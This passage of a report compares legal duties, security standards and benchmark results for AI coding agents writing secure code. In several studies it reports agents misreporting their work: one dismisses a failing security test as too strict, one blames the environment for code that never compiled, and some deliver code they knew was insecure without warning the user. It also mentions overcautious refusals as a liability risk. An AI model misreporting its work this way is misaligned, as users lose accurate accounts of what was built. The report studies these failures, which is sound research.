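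The effect of a disclaimer on these claims varies by jurisdiction. In the United States, an "as is" clause usually removes the implied warranties of quality and fitness. English law lets businesses exclude such terms in contracts with each other, but generally only as far as is reasonable. A trader's standard terms cannot remove the statutory rights of British or EU consumers. Under the Digital Content Directive, a product may fall below the normal standard only if the trader specifically points out which characteristic does so and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this. The test for setting aside a default requirement is similar, in that a protection is removed only when the user's words actually cover it.

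### EU rules on cybersecurity and product liability

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, covers connectable hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then assess the risks of a product, ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, give it a secure default configuration and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. The Act also requires regular security tests, so manufacturers cannot satisfy the rule on known vulnerabilities by not looking for them.

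The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A company that sells software written by an agent is therefore the manufacturer of that software. A vendor that sells the agent as an installable program also has duties, but they cover the security of the agent itself, not everything customers build with it. The Act excludes most software that people use only through a website. It probably wouldn't cover the importer if the company only hosted the project-sharing application, but probably would if the company also sold an installable version.

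The revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, lets injured people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving negligence, and it expressly covers software as a product. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still govern earlier ones. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements. If the manufacturer has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, the court presumes a defect. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract.

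The directive covers only some of the harm that an insecure importer can do. If an attacker uses it to destroy a family's photographs, the family could claim for the loss, because the directive covers the destruction of data that people do not use professionally. If the attacker copies customers' invoices, the customers would have to rely on data protection law. The directive's preamble also classes "the mere source code of software" as information, not a product. A developer whose agent produced a bad function may therefore have no claim under the directive for the function itself, although the application the developer releases is a product.

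Official guidance goes further than these laws but does not bind anyone. In 2023 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published principles for software that is "secure by design". The first is that manufacturers should take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes and not leave customers to harden the product themselves. CISA and the FBI issued an alert in 2024 urging manufacturers to eliminate path traversal vulnerabilities from their products. The British government's voluntary Software Security Code of Practice (2025) sets similar expectations for organisations that develop or sell software. Courts can consult such documents when deciding what reasonable care involves, so they may matter even to companies that never signed up to them.

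### Who bears which duty

Most of the legal duties fall on the business that ships the code, but that business doesn't control everything that makes the code insecure. The table lists each party's legal duties separately from what else it is fair to expect given that party's position. One company may appear in more than one row. Anthropic, for example, both develops the models behind Claude Code and sells the tool.

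| Party | What it controls | Main legal duties | What else users can fairly ask of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, testing and published rules of behaviour | Contract and consumer law towards its own customers | Train the model to include common protections, and publish how often it does |
| Tool vendor | Standing instructions, permissions, automatic checks and sometimes hosting | The same, plus the security of the tool itself | Check code before publication, and explain risks in words the user understands |
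| Business that ships the code | The purpose, the access policy and the decision to release | Product security, product liability and data protection | Tell the agent about the deployment, and review what it produces |

One advantage of putting every duty on the business, as the last party, is that a harmed customer knows whom to sue. The business also knows things that the model developer cannot, such as whether guests should be able to import projects. But when a model repeats the same weakness in thousands of applications, removing it once in training takes less work than removing it thousands of times in review. Making the model developer liable for every flaw would still be a mistake, because the developer would then have a reason to make agents refuse risky work or add excessive warnings, even for users who knew what they were doing.

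### A professional team and a choir director

Suppose one of five engineers at the software company that runs the project-sharing application asks the agent for the import feature. The engineer can reasonably expect the agent to write code that keeps files inside the project's folder, uses JSON instead of pickle, and refuses links to internal addresses. If the code base has no rule on who may import and the agent has to guess, it should state the guess in its description of the change, for example "any team member can import, guests cannot".

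That sentence helps even an engineer who reads every line, because a missing permission check leaves nothing on the screen to notice. The engineers still have to confirm the policy, set the firewall rule that separates the web server from internal machines, and decide whether the feature is ready. Because the company is a business customer, implied terms add little to whatever protection it can negotiate. If it also sells an installable version in the EU and attackers begin to exploit the importer there, it has 24 hours after learning of the attacks to send the first warning.

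Now suppose that a volunteer choir director makes the same request on a platform that writes and hosts the application. Several choirs use the site to share rehearsal folders. The director tries the import, sees the folder appear and concludes that it works. The director would not understand a request to review the changes, so the agent should add the path check without asking. But the director can decide who should have access better than any engineer, so the agent should ask about authorisation in terms of choirs: "Should a member of one choir be able to add folders to another choir's page?"

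A choir director who builds the choir's website as a hobby probably counts as a consumer, and in the EU could demand normal security from the platform despite an "as is" clause. But the director also operates the site, which stores singers' names and email addresses. European data protection law requires operators to protect this data appropriately, even if they cannot read code, so the director has a legal duty that only the platform can carry out.

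This is a good reason to expect more from a platform that writes, hosts and publishes an application than from a tool that hands code to an engineer. The platform can upload a malicious archive to a test copy of the site before publishing it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* reports that agents recognised risks and still produced insecure code, and recommends that unresolved risks block further progress instead of ending up in warnings or code comments. A block helps the choir director only if the agent can also repair the problem, because someone who cannot read code cannot judge whether the alarm is false. The engineers can judge this, so the platform could let them override the block and record their reason.

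An agent cannot always tell whether a user is a software professional. The platform and the vocabulary of the request give some indication, but professionals also write short, casual requests. The safest policy is to give all users the same basic protections and vary only the explanation. A question in plain language may take an engineer a few extra seconds, but a director who doesn't understand a technical question may publish an unprotected site.

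## Which security standard should set the minimum

To give every user the same basic protections, an agent needs a list of them, and the published lists differ in kind as well as in content. Some rank common flaws, some set rules for writing code in a particular language, and others describe how a company should organise its development. The agent would build the importer differently depending on which list it treated as its minimum.

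### The main candidates

| Kind | Standard | Current edition | Size | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | OWASP Top 10 | 2025 | 10 categories | Broken access control (1st) |
| Ranked list | CWE Top 25 | 2025 | 25 weaknesses | Missing authorisation (4th) |
| Ranked list | CWE Top 10 of exploited weaknesses | 2025 | 10 weaknesses | Operating system command injection (1st) |
| Language rules | SEI CERT standards | C and C++ 2016, Java 2011, with later changes online | 83 rules specific to C++, about 300 guidelines for C | Safely extract files from a ZIP stream (Java) |
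| Verifiable requirements | OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) | 5.0.0, May 2025 | About 350 requirements | Protect against operating system command injection |
| General practices | OWASP Secure Coding Practices | 2.1 | About 200 practices | Validate all data that comes from the client |
| Process framework | NIST Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) | 1.1, 2022 | 19 practices | Review the code for vulnerabilities |

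The ranked lists are meant to direct attention to the worst problems. MITRE compiles the CWE Top 25 every year from public vulnerability records. The 2025 list drew on 39,080 of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed*. MITRE scores each weakness by how many of the recorded vulnerabilities it caused and how severe they were on average. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* applies the same scoring to 182 vulnerabilities, all from CISA's catalogue of those that attackers have exploited.

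The two rankings differ a lot. Cross-site scripting, which makes a website run an attacker's script in other visitors' browsers, is first in the Top 25 but tenth among exploited weaknesses. Operating system command injection, in which user input becomes part of a command that the server runs, is ninth in the Top 25 but first among exploited weaknesses. Missing authorisation is fourth in the Top 25 and absent from the exploited ten. MITRE warns that attacks on authorisation can be hard to detect, so this absence doesn't show that the weakness is harmless.

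The OWASP Top 10 uses broader categories. Its 2025 edition puts more weight on supply chains and configuration than on traditional coding errors, as ThaiCERT's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Highlights Supply Chain Risks and Misconfiguration of Systems* (2025) notes.

The CERT standards deal much more directly with code. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) illustrates each rule with code that breaks it and code that follows it, and separates rules from recommendations. SEI calls a guideline a rule only if breaking it is likely to cause a harmful defect, it doesn't rely on annotations or assumptions, and a tool or a human inspector can determine whether code conforms. Code that breaks a recommendation isn't necessarily defective. MathWorks' *CERT C Rules and Recommendations* counted 121 rules and 187 recommendations for C in July 2019.

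OWASP wrote ASVS for people who test or build web applications. Each requirement begins with "Verify that", has a number, and belongs to one of three cumulative levels. In the previous edition, 4.0.3, level 1 contained the requirements that a tester could check from outside, without the source code. SoftwareMill, a software consultancy, says this made level 1 so large that some teams never completed it or avoided the standard.

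ASVS 5.0 instead sorts requirements into levels by priority. OWASP's *ASVS の使い方*, the Japanese edition of its guide to using the standard, explains that levels 1 and 2 generally contain the requirements that reduce risk most. Level 3 contains additional layers of defence and requirements for narrower areas. About a fifth of requirements are now at level 1, according to *OWASP : Application Security Verification Standard*.

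The Secure Coding Practices are a checklist of short reminders for web developers. OWASP has archived the project and moved the checklist into its Developer Guide. NIST, the American standards institute, publishes the SSDF for organisations. One of its tasks is to follow secure coding practices suited to the language and environment, so a company that adopts the SSDF still has to choose one of the other standards.

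### Turning a weakness into a requirement

The full CWE catalogue is unsuitable as a minimum, even though it is the most complete option, because it lists flaws instead of requirements that code can comply with. For unsafe deserialisation, MITRE lists several mitigations at different stages of development. One is to fill in a new object instead of restoring the old one, as the repaired importer does. Another is to mark sensitive fields as `transient`, a Java keyword that Python doesn't have. The entry doesn't specify which of these a given program needs, so the developer has to decide.

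To make a requirement out of a weakness, somebody has to add four things. For path traversal in the importer, they might be:

- **Scope:** the program writes files under names that people outside the team can choose.
- **Required result:** every file ends up inside the project's own folder.
- **Check:** importing an archive that contains `../outside.txt` creates no file in the folder above, and an ordinary project still imports correctly.
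- **Exception:** the owner has named another folder to which archives may write.

General practices need similar additions. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications*, Yarotskyi, D'Abruzzo Pereira and Campos (2026) asked five language models whether 42 Java functions followed OWASP's 16 practices for validating input. Experts had already labelled each practice as followed, not followed or not applicable for each function. One prompt gave only OWASP's description of the practice, while another also spelled out what counted as following it. For example, a method failed server-side validation if it relied only on checks in the visitor's browser. These explicit conditions made the models' judgements more reliable. Supplying the code of every function that the method called could add noise. The models were all from 2025 or earlier, but a newer one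 would still have to guess what a vaguely worded practice covers.

### The importer under each standard

SEI publishes CERT standards for C, C++, Java, Perl and Android, but not for Python, so the table below shows which CERT rules would apply to a Java version of the importer.

It also includes a fifth weakness, unlimited decompression (CWE-409). The importer unpacks whatever it receives, and a small archive can expand to many times its size. The Python guide from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, includes a 0.58 MB archive that unpacks into four files of 150 MB each. A larger archive could fill the server's memory or disk.

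| Weakness | CWE Top 25 | Exploited ten | OWASP Top 10 category | CERT for Java | ASVS 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 6th | 6th | Broken access control | IDS04-J | Level 1, with a stricter rule at level 3 |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 15th | 5th | Software and data integrity failures | SER12-J | Level 2 |
| Missing authorisation | 4th | Absent | Broken access control | No specific rule | Level 1 |
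| Server-side request forgery | 22nd | Absent | Broken access control | No specific rule | Level 2 |
| Unlimited decompression | Absent | Absent | No obvious category | IDS04-J | Level 2 |

The Top 25 includes all four of the original weaknesses, so it would be a good reminder of what to look for, but it would not tell the agent what to write. The Top 10 is even less specific, since its broken access control category covers three quite different repairs. WSO2's *OWASP Top 10* shows how a software company can fill this gap by linking each category to principles and code in its own guide for Java and Go.

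CERT is far more specific. SEI's *IDS04-J. Safely extract files from ZipInputStream* requires the program to resolve each path before checking it and to limit how much it unpacks. The sample code stops at about 100 MB or 1,024 files, although SEI notes that the right limit depends on the platform and its use. The program has to count the bytes as it unpacks them, because an attacker can forge the size stated in the archive. For the settings file, *SER12-J. Prevent deserialization of untrusted data* requires a check that the data contains only trusted classes. But no CERT rule covers who may import into which team. The *Introduction* to SEI's C standard calls conformance "necessary (but not sufficient)" and says a system also needs a secure design.

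The sample code for archives has its own flaw. It accepts a file if the file's full path begins with the full path of the permitted folder. For project 81 that folder is `/srv/projects/81`, but `/srv/projects/810/logo.png` begins with the same characters, so a malicious archive could write into project 810. Google's version, in Android Developers' *Zip Path Traversal*, puts a separator after the folder name, which rejects that path. The rule itself is sound, but an agent that copies the sample will reproduce the flaw, which it will notice if it tests the result.

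ASVS covers all five weaknesses, but developers need some judgement to apply it. A level 1 requirement in OWASP's *V5*, the chapter on file handling, is to build file paths from trusted data or strictly validate user-supplied names. The importer's path check should satisfy it. A level 3 requirement is to ignore any user-supplied path when unpacking an archive. Taken literally, this would turn `drawings/plan.png` into `plan.png` and lose the project's folders. The importer could comply by storing files under generated names and keeping the folder structure in its database, but that is a much larger change than a four-line check.

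The two standards seem to disagree on archive size. ASVS requires the program to check the archive against a maximum size before unpacking it, but SEI gives a check of the stated size as an example of bad code. A program can satisfy both by rejecting archives that state too large a size and then counting the real bytes.

SEI and OWASP each have a rule for unpacking archives, and both give it low priority. SEI rates its rule, IDS04-J, as low severity and puts it in the last of three priority groups, even though the same page describes how an attacker can use a malicious archive to run commands on the victim's machine. OWASP puts its rule at level 3. Those ratings may be sensible across all software, since most programs never unpack archives from untrusted sources, but the rule is among the most important for programs that do.

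The two remaining candidates add little here. The Secure Coding Practices would remind the agent to validate input on the server and restrict access to authorised users. The SSDF would have the team assess threats, review the code and test it, and the importer's quality would depend on how well the team did this.

### Comparing the standards on five criteria

A default minimum should let someone check whether code complies, and it should cover the language and kind of program being written. It should also be stricter where more is at stake, up to date, and accepted by the people it affects.

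| Standard | Can someone check compliance? | What does it cover? | Does it scale with risk? | Is it current? | Who accepts it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked lists | No | Web applications (Top 10) or software in general (CWE) | No | Yes | Widely known among developers |
| CERT | Yes, often by hand | Five languages and platforms | Ranks rules, not programs | Partly | Large software companies |
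| ASVS | Yes, often by hand | Web applications in any language | Yes, in three levels | Yes | Testers and buyers of web software |
| Secure Coding Practices | Only with added conditions | Mostly web applications | No | No | Researchers and trainers |
| SSDF | Only the process | Any software | Yes, at the organisation's discretion | Under revision | Suppliers to the American government |

Some guidelines are checkable, but not by a scanner. SEI's *Rosecheckers Code* sorts 220 of the guidelines for C by how well one scanner enforces them. The scanner catches every violation of 57, but no tool that relies on static analysis alone could enforce 48 others, so a reviewer or a test has to cover those.

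The main weakness of the two strongest candidates, ASVS and CERT, is their limited coverage. ASVS is for web applications and services, so it offers little guidance for thermostat firmware. CERT covers firmware in C well, but Yarotskyi and colleagues note that its rules often lack web-specific context, such as how to handle HTTP requests. For Python, an agent could combine ASVS with OpenSSF's guide. MITRE's catalogue has included a list of the weaknesses that the guide addresses since October 2026.

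The CERT standards also show how rules go out of date. SEI's *Establishing Coding Requirements for Non-Safety Critical C++* (2016) described two sets of C++ rules, from 2005 and 2008, as outdated and presented SEI's own rules as covering C++11 and C++14. SEI's C++ edition is now ten years old, and the language has had three more versions since. Old rules on memory or arithmetic are often still correct, but they don't cover newer features. The online text of the C standard is more recent than the published edition, though SEI warns that it is a work in progress and that many pages are incomplete or contain errors.

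There is good evidence that professionals accept these standards. SEI reports that Cisco made CERT C a baseline for its products in 2011 and that Oracle built the CERT standards into its own. SEI also tries to leave out rules that lack broad consensus. OWASP notes that an accreditation programme for security testing companies uses ASVS. The App Defense Alliance, an industry group that sets security requirements for apps, uses it too. But nobody seems to have asked people like the choir director about them. Professional acceptance supports the claim that a competent developer would recognise a requirement, but it doesn't show that users want it.

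### Four ways to choose the minimum

With **one low minimum standard for all code**, nobody would have to classify the program. The choir director and the engineer would get the same protections, and a vendor could publish a compliance rate that meant the same thing to every customer.

An importer could meet ASVS level 1, the natural minimum for web applications, and still load pickle files and fetch internal addresses, because edition 5.0 puts the requirements against both at level 2. Edition 4.0.3 had safe deserialisation at level 1, as Cornucopia's *Deserialization Prevention* shows, so a few years ago the same minimum would have ruled out the pickle file. OWASP made level 1 smaller to help teams of people get started, but that reason is weaker for an agent that can write a JSON loader in seconds. Yardeni (2026), a member of the ASVS working group, also stresses that the levels no longer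 stand for "minimum", "standard" and "advanced".

**A level chosen from context** would suit the importer better. OWASP's *ASVS process*, written for the previous edition of ASVS, recommends level 2 for most applications, including those with sensitive data. It reserves level 3 for the most critical ones, such as those that hold medical records. Level 2 would require the project-sharing application to protect against all five of the importer's weaknesses.

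The agent has to know the context, which a request may not reveal. "A site where my patients can send me their records" makes the context fairly clear, but "add an import button" doesn't indicate whose data the application holds. A single level for the whole application is also too coarse. A clinic's website at level 3 would get the rule that flattens folders, even if its archives need them.

**Using the project's own standard first** leaves the decision to people who know the system. GitHub's *How to define security requirements for your OSS project* (2021) recommends that maintainers of open-source projects use ASVS to identify the requirements that suit their projects. The British Department for Education has a similar standard for its own services, which tells developers to limit the size and number of files in a compressed upload.

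Such a document can also settle conflicts between published standards. The C++ Core Guidelines advise against `do` loops, while SEI avoids banning parts of the language so that teams with older code can adopt its rules. An agent working on a twenty-year-old program needs to be told which standard the team follows. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing a safe, secure system* likewise argues that, for C, no ready-made standard is likely to fit an organisation perfectly.

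But many small projects have no written standard, and an existing one may be weak or out of date. The Department for Education's rule on compressed files cites "12.1", which is the section on file uploads in ASVS 4.0.3. In version 5.0, files are covered in chapter 5, and 12.1 covers encrypted connections. A developer or agent who looked up the number in the current version would find the wrong requirement. For this reason, OWASP recommends including the version in every reference.

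The usual default also still applies to anything that the project's standard leaves out.

Using secure frameworks in place of rules would remove the need to remember each check. Pixee's *Class ZipSecurity*, a Java library, replaces the ordinary ZIP reader with one that checks for paths leading outside the archive's root. A developer who uses it everywhere doesn't have to write the check, and a reviewer can search for places that still use the ordinary reader. Frameworks work especially well for agents, which tend to follow the patterns already in a code base.

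But a library can protect only what its author anticipated, and the flaw in Python's tar filter shows that it can also fail at its main job. Access control is harder to put in a library. Jeff Williams, who created the OWASP Top 10, says in longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list* that standard mechanisms exist but most applications have specialised needs. A framework can refuse every import until someone has written a permission rule, which is better than letting them forget it, but someone still has to decide what the rule should be. The agent also needs a standard for choosing the framework.

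The best minimum combines parts of all four, and the program's features determine which requirements apply. The importer unpacks archives, restores saved settings, fetches links and changes a team's data, so the agent should apply the requirements for those four activities, whatever their level. ASVS supplies most of the wording, and a guide to the language supplies the details. The project's own standard can add requirements, or relax them for a stated reason. A well-maintained library is often the easiest way to comply. The level still helps in deciding how much extra protection to add, such as a storage quota for each user.

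This approach relies on the agent to recognise the relevant features. No published standard sorts all its requirements this way, but some ASVS chapters apply only to applications that use a particular technology, such as live video.

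## How often agents write secure code without being asked

Choosing a minimum standard would matter less if agents already met it without being asked. Researchers have been trying since 2021 to measure how often they do, and published failure rates range from under 40% to over 90%. Much of the spread comes from differences in how teams chose tasks and what they counted as secure.

### From short completions to whole projects

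In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early assistant that suggested code as the programmer typed. They gave it the beginnings of short C and Python programs, each designed around a high-risk weakness, and checked the completions by hand and with the CodeQL scanner. Kadam reports that about 40% of the 1,689 programs were vulnerable. The team did not test whether the programs worked, so a program that didn't work could still count as secure.

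*BaxBench* (Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested security with attacks instead of a scanner. It had models write complete web backends (the server side of an application), then ran functional tests and attacks against them to calculate a secure-and-working rate. According to Kadam, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs.

Each BaxBench program starts from an empty folder, whereas most professional work changes existing software. SusVibes tests agents inside real Python projects by removing a feature that once had a vulnerability fixed and asking the agent to write it again. Wu and colleagues put the average solution at 175 lines, compared with about 20 in Pearce's tasks. Most of the working solutions were insecure, even when the request hinted at the vulnerability.

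### Building the Last Secure Code Benchmark

Wu and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark covers more languages and more of the CWE Top 25 than its predecessors. It starts with 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. The team drew 115 of them from public records, favouring hard cases, meaning large projects where the fix changed many files and lines. Five security specialists built the other 35, all in Java, from vulnerabilities in their own companies' code.

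Each vulnerability yields three tasks, for a total of 450. The agent receives a project with some code missing and a specification of what that code must do. The smallest task removes only the functions that contained the vulnerability, the next removes the whole files containing those functions, and the largest usually removes up to 8,000 lines around them. On average, the agent has to replace 155, 1,782 and 4,120 lines respectively.

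Wu and colleagues left any mention of security out of the specification so that it would resemble an ordinary request. This is hard because a precise description can give away the fix or even rule it out. In one task, a service attaches storage drives by running a system command. If the specification required the service to pass the command to a shell as a single string, every faithful solution would risk injection. If it required a list of separate arguments, the agent would not have to think about injection. The specification therefore states what the command must do and leaves open how the service runs it.

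A language model drafted these specifications without access to the repairs. In a second pass, with access to the repairs, it rewrote any clause that was true of only the vulnerable version or only the repaired one. The specialists then reviewed every clause.

The team also replaced the security tests that came with the public cases, because many of them searched the source code for certain words, and a program could pass by containing the right comment. To check the new tests, they pasted each repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which don't affect how the program behaves, and discarded any case in which the result passed.

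Several of the authors work for Alibaba. Its model Qwen3.8-Max drafted the specifications, helped write the tests and was one of the six models tested. It came third, so there is no obvious sign that its involvement helped it.

### What the six agents wrote

The agents could build and run each project and write their own tests, but they could not see the official tests or use the internet.

| Model | Working | Secure and working | Secure and working at all three sizes |
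|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 2.0% |

Even with the best model, a user who accepted any working code would have received the vulnerability on about two tasks in three. Kimi-K3 had the highest share of working code but the lowest share of code that was also secure. The last column shows that the successes were unreliable. Claude Fable 5 avoided the same vulnerability at all three sizes in only 12% of cases.

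Agents that took more steps did not write more secure code. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps per task, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many and did worse. Larger tasks did not lead to less secure code either. GPT-5.6-Sol's secure-and-working rate rose from 20.0% on the smallest tasks to 30.7% on the largest. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a small gap makes the agent more likely to recreate the original, vulnerable function, whereas an agent that writes a whole module chooses its own checks.

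The type of weakness mattered more than the choice of model:

| Type of weakness | Vulnerabilities | Secure and working, all six models |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 23.9% |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 7 | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 2.4% |
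| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% |

The last two rates represent three successes in 126 attempts and one in 144. Agents did best where the protection is part of writing the code carefully and worst where it depends on an unstated policy. The rates for the importer's weaknesses were 23.1% for path traversal, 19.0% for unsafe deserialisation and 2.4% for request forgery. The 5.6% rate for missing authorisation comes from a single vulnerability.

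One of the Java tasks closely resembles the importer. The agent has to rewrite a service that exports a program's settings as an archive of YAML files and imports them again. YAML is a text format for data, but the Java library in this project will by default create any object named in a file, much as pickle does. Kimi-K3 read eleven other files, wrote the service, and tested it with 33 checks of its own, none of which tried a malicious archive. It also found and fixed a fault in how the service handled corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used the default loader. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe loader and passed both sets of tests.

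Sometimes every model made the same mistake. In one task, the missing code described a password setting for syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. The neighbouring settings all appeared in the tool's reports, so all six models made the password appear there too. Claude Fable 5 ran the finished program, saw the new settings in a report, and called this intended behaviour.

The specialists also examined 20 failures from each model. Kimi-K3 tended to leave out whatever the specification did not mention, and when one of its own tests revealed a security problem, it could dismiss the test as too strict and leave the problem unfixed. GLM-5.3 often allowed an action when the specification was ambiguous, and it wrote some checks that no other code called. Qwen3.8-Max mostly failed because of problems such as deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever.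 DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes attributed a failed build to the environment and submitted code that had never compiled. Some of Claude Fable 5's attempts also failed because Anthropic's safety filters blocked them.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability, so the benchmark may understate how secure their code would be in a new project. The Java tasks provide a rough check, because the specialists based them on company code that the models are unlikely to have memorised. Claude Fable 5 scored 34% on these tasks, which is higher than its score on the whole benchmark, but the six models together scored only 17.8%, compared with 21.3% overall. The comparison is imperfect because Java has more than its share of the difficult weaknesses, but memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

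### The same tasks with a one-sentence reminder

Wu and colleagues then reran all 450 tasks on four of the models, adding a sentence that asked for code that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". GPT-5.6-Sol's secure-and-working rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, GLM-5.3's from 21.3% to 38.2%, and Qwen3.8-Max's from 22.0% to 37.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one point. The share of working code changed by no more than about three points.

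In Farinha's terms, many of the original failures were therefore failures of specification. GPT-5.6-Sol could write secure code for at least another fifth of the tasks, but did so only when asked. A default requirement is meant to prevent this kind of failure.

The remaining failures are harder to classify. The three models that responded to the reminder reached about 50% on memory safety, paths and deserialisation, but stayed near the bottom on request forgery and information exposure. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models lack some secure-coding knowledge. The models may instead know the protections but not see that they apply, since the reminder didn't mention any particular danger.

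### Copying flaws from the surrounding code

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents copy security flaws from a project's existing code. They gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of the nearby code.

In one experiment with 96 tasks, three agents wrote new web backends in a folder that already held up to five finished ones. The agents did not need the existing backends, which came in secure and insecure versions. Compared with having no existing backends, insecure ones lowered the share of new backends that were both secure and working by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

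The other experiment used 20 pairs of tasks in five established C and C++ projects, such as the video software FFmpeg. For each pair, the researchers removed a piece of code that had once contained a memory error and found similar code elsewhere in the project. The similar code had the necessary check in one version of the task but not in the other. Averaged over five agents, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when the check was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%.

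The 3.4-point figure compares insecure code with no code, while the 35.4-point figure compares it with secure code. Comparing insecure with secure code in the web backends gives a difference of 7.8 points. That is still far below 35.4, probably because the C and C++ tasks required the agent to use the surrounding code. The researchers also chose only places with a close parallel elsewhere in the project, so the average effect across a whole code base is likely to be smaller.

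Sun and colleagues also varied the instructions. Telling agents to follow the project's structure and style widened the gap between the secure and insecure versions of the C and C++ tasks from 25–49 percentage points to 39–55. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code, or asking for security best practice, narrowed it to 11–32. When asked for best practice, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time in the secure version and 68% of the time in the insecure one.

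In the web backends, the warning about bugs weakened the influence of both good and bad examples, which suggests that agents became less likely to copy any example. Flaws in the examples had little effect when they could not occur in the new program. Repairing old queries before asking an agent for new ones therefore also makes the new ones more likely to be secure.

When the researchers asked three agents to review their own insecure C and C++ solutions for bugs, the agents identified the exact vulnerability in 69.9% of cases on average. Asked separately why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. Explanations given afterwards may not identify the real cause, but the paired tasks independently show that the surrounding code made a difference.

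The agents rarely warned about vulnerabilities unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in its final message for 11.8% of its insecure solutions and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did. Agents caught 70% of vulnerabilities when asked to review the code, but the researchers asked only about code they knew to be insecure, so the study does not show how often the same question would produce a false alarm.

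### Applications already online

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* comes closer to real use. It draws on 9,041 open-source applications in which Claude Code or Lovable, a platform that builds applications from conversation, had written at least 90% of the code. Of these, 984 were web applications that were online, and 200 of those were chosen at random. AI agents audited each one four times and produced 11,150 reports, most of them duplicates or false alarms. Two authors checked the remaining candidates against the code and the live site, and kept a vulnerability only if both judged it exploitable.

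Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed vulnerability. There were 1,186 in total, about six per application, and two thirds were rated high or critical. Broken access control affected 64% of the applications, injection 54%, and faulty authentication 51.5%.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* attributes 55.5% of the vulnerabilities to "hidden security rules", which correspond to unmet default requirements. But the analysis relied mainly on the code, its comments and its change history, which don't include most of the users' requests. Some users may have asked for security and not received it, or knowingly chosen to do without it.

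A second experiment did control the request. The authors restored projects to their state just before 70 of the vulnerabilities appeared and asked for the same feature again in a short, non-expert prompt. GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range model, brought back the vulnerability in 25.7% of 210 runs. They then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Vulnerability came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| "Ready for production" added to the request | 11.0% |
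| Security instructions added to the agent | 11.9% |
| Request for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request to review the changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% |

The detailed requests did worst, apparently because the agent followed them exactly and used less of its own judgement. Chance also had a large influence, with three identical runs giving mixed results in 22% of the combinations of vulnerability and setting. In about a fifth of the runs that brought back a vulnerability, the agent had acknowledged the risk at some point and still delivered the insecure code.

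### Whether newer models do better

Much of the evidence on successive models comes from companies that sell security products and so benefit from concern about insecure code. One of them, Veracode, gives models short programming tasks with no security instruction and scans the results for SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's records. In the summer, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found an average pass rate of 56% and a high of 68%. In October, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest at 73%.

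*AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) compares the October results with those from July. Pass rates rose from 87% to 87.4% for weak cryptography, from 83% to 83.7% for SQL injection, and from 15% to 18% for cross-site scripting. By elimination, most of the overall gain must come from log injection. Veracode also presented 73% as a record, up from a previous high of 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. If the tasks stayed the same, the best score has risen by one percentage point in a year.

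These pass rates also don't measure how often the code is both secure and working. Veracode (2026) reports that nearly all the code compiles, but that is a much weaker test than checking that it does what the user wanted.

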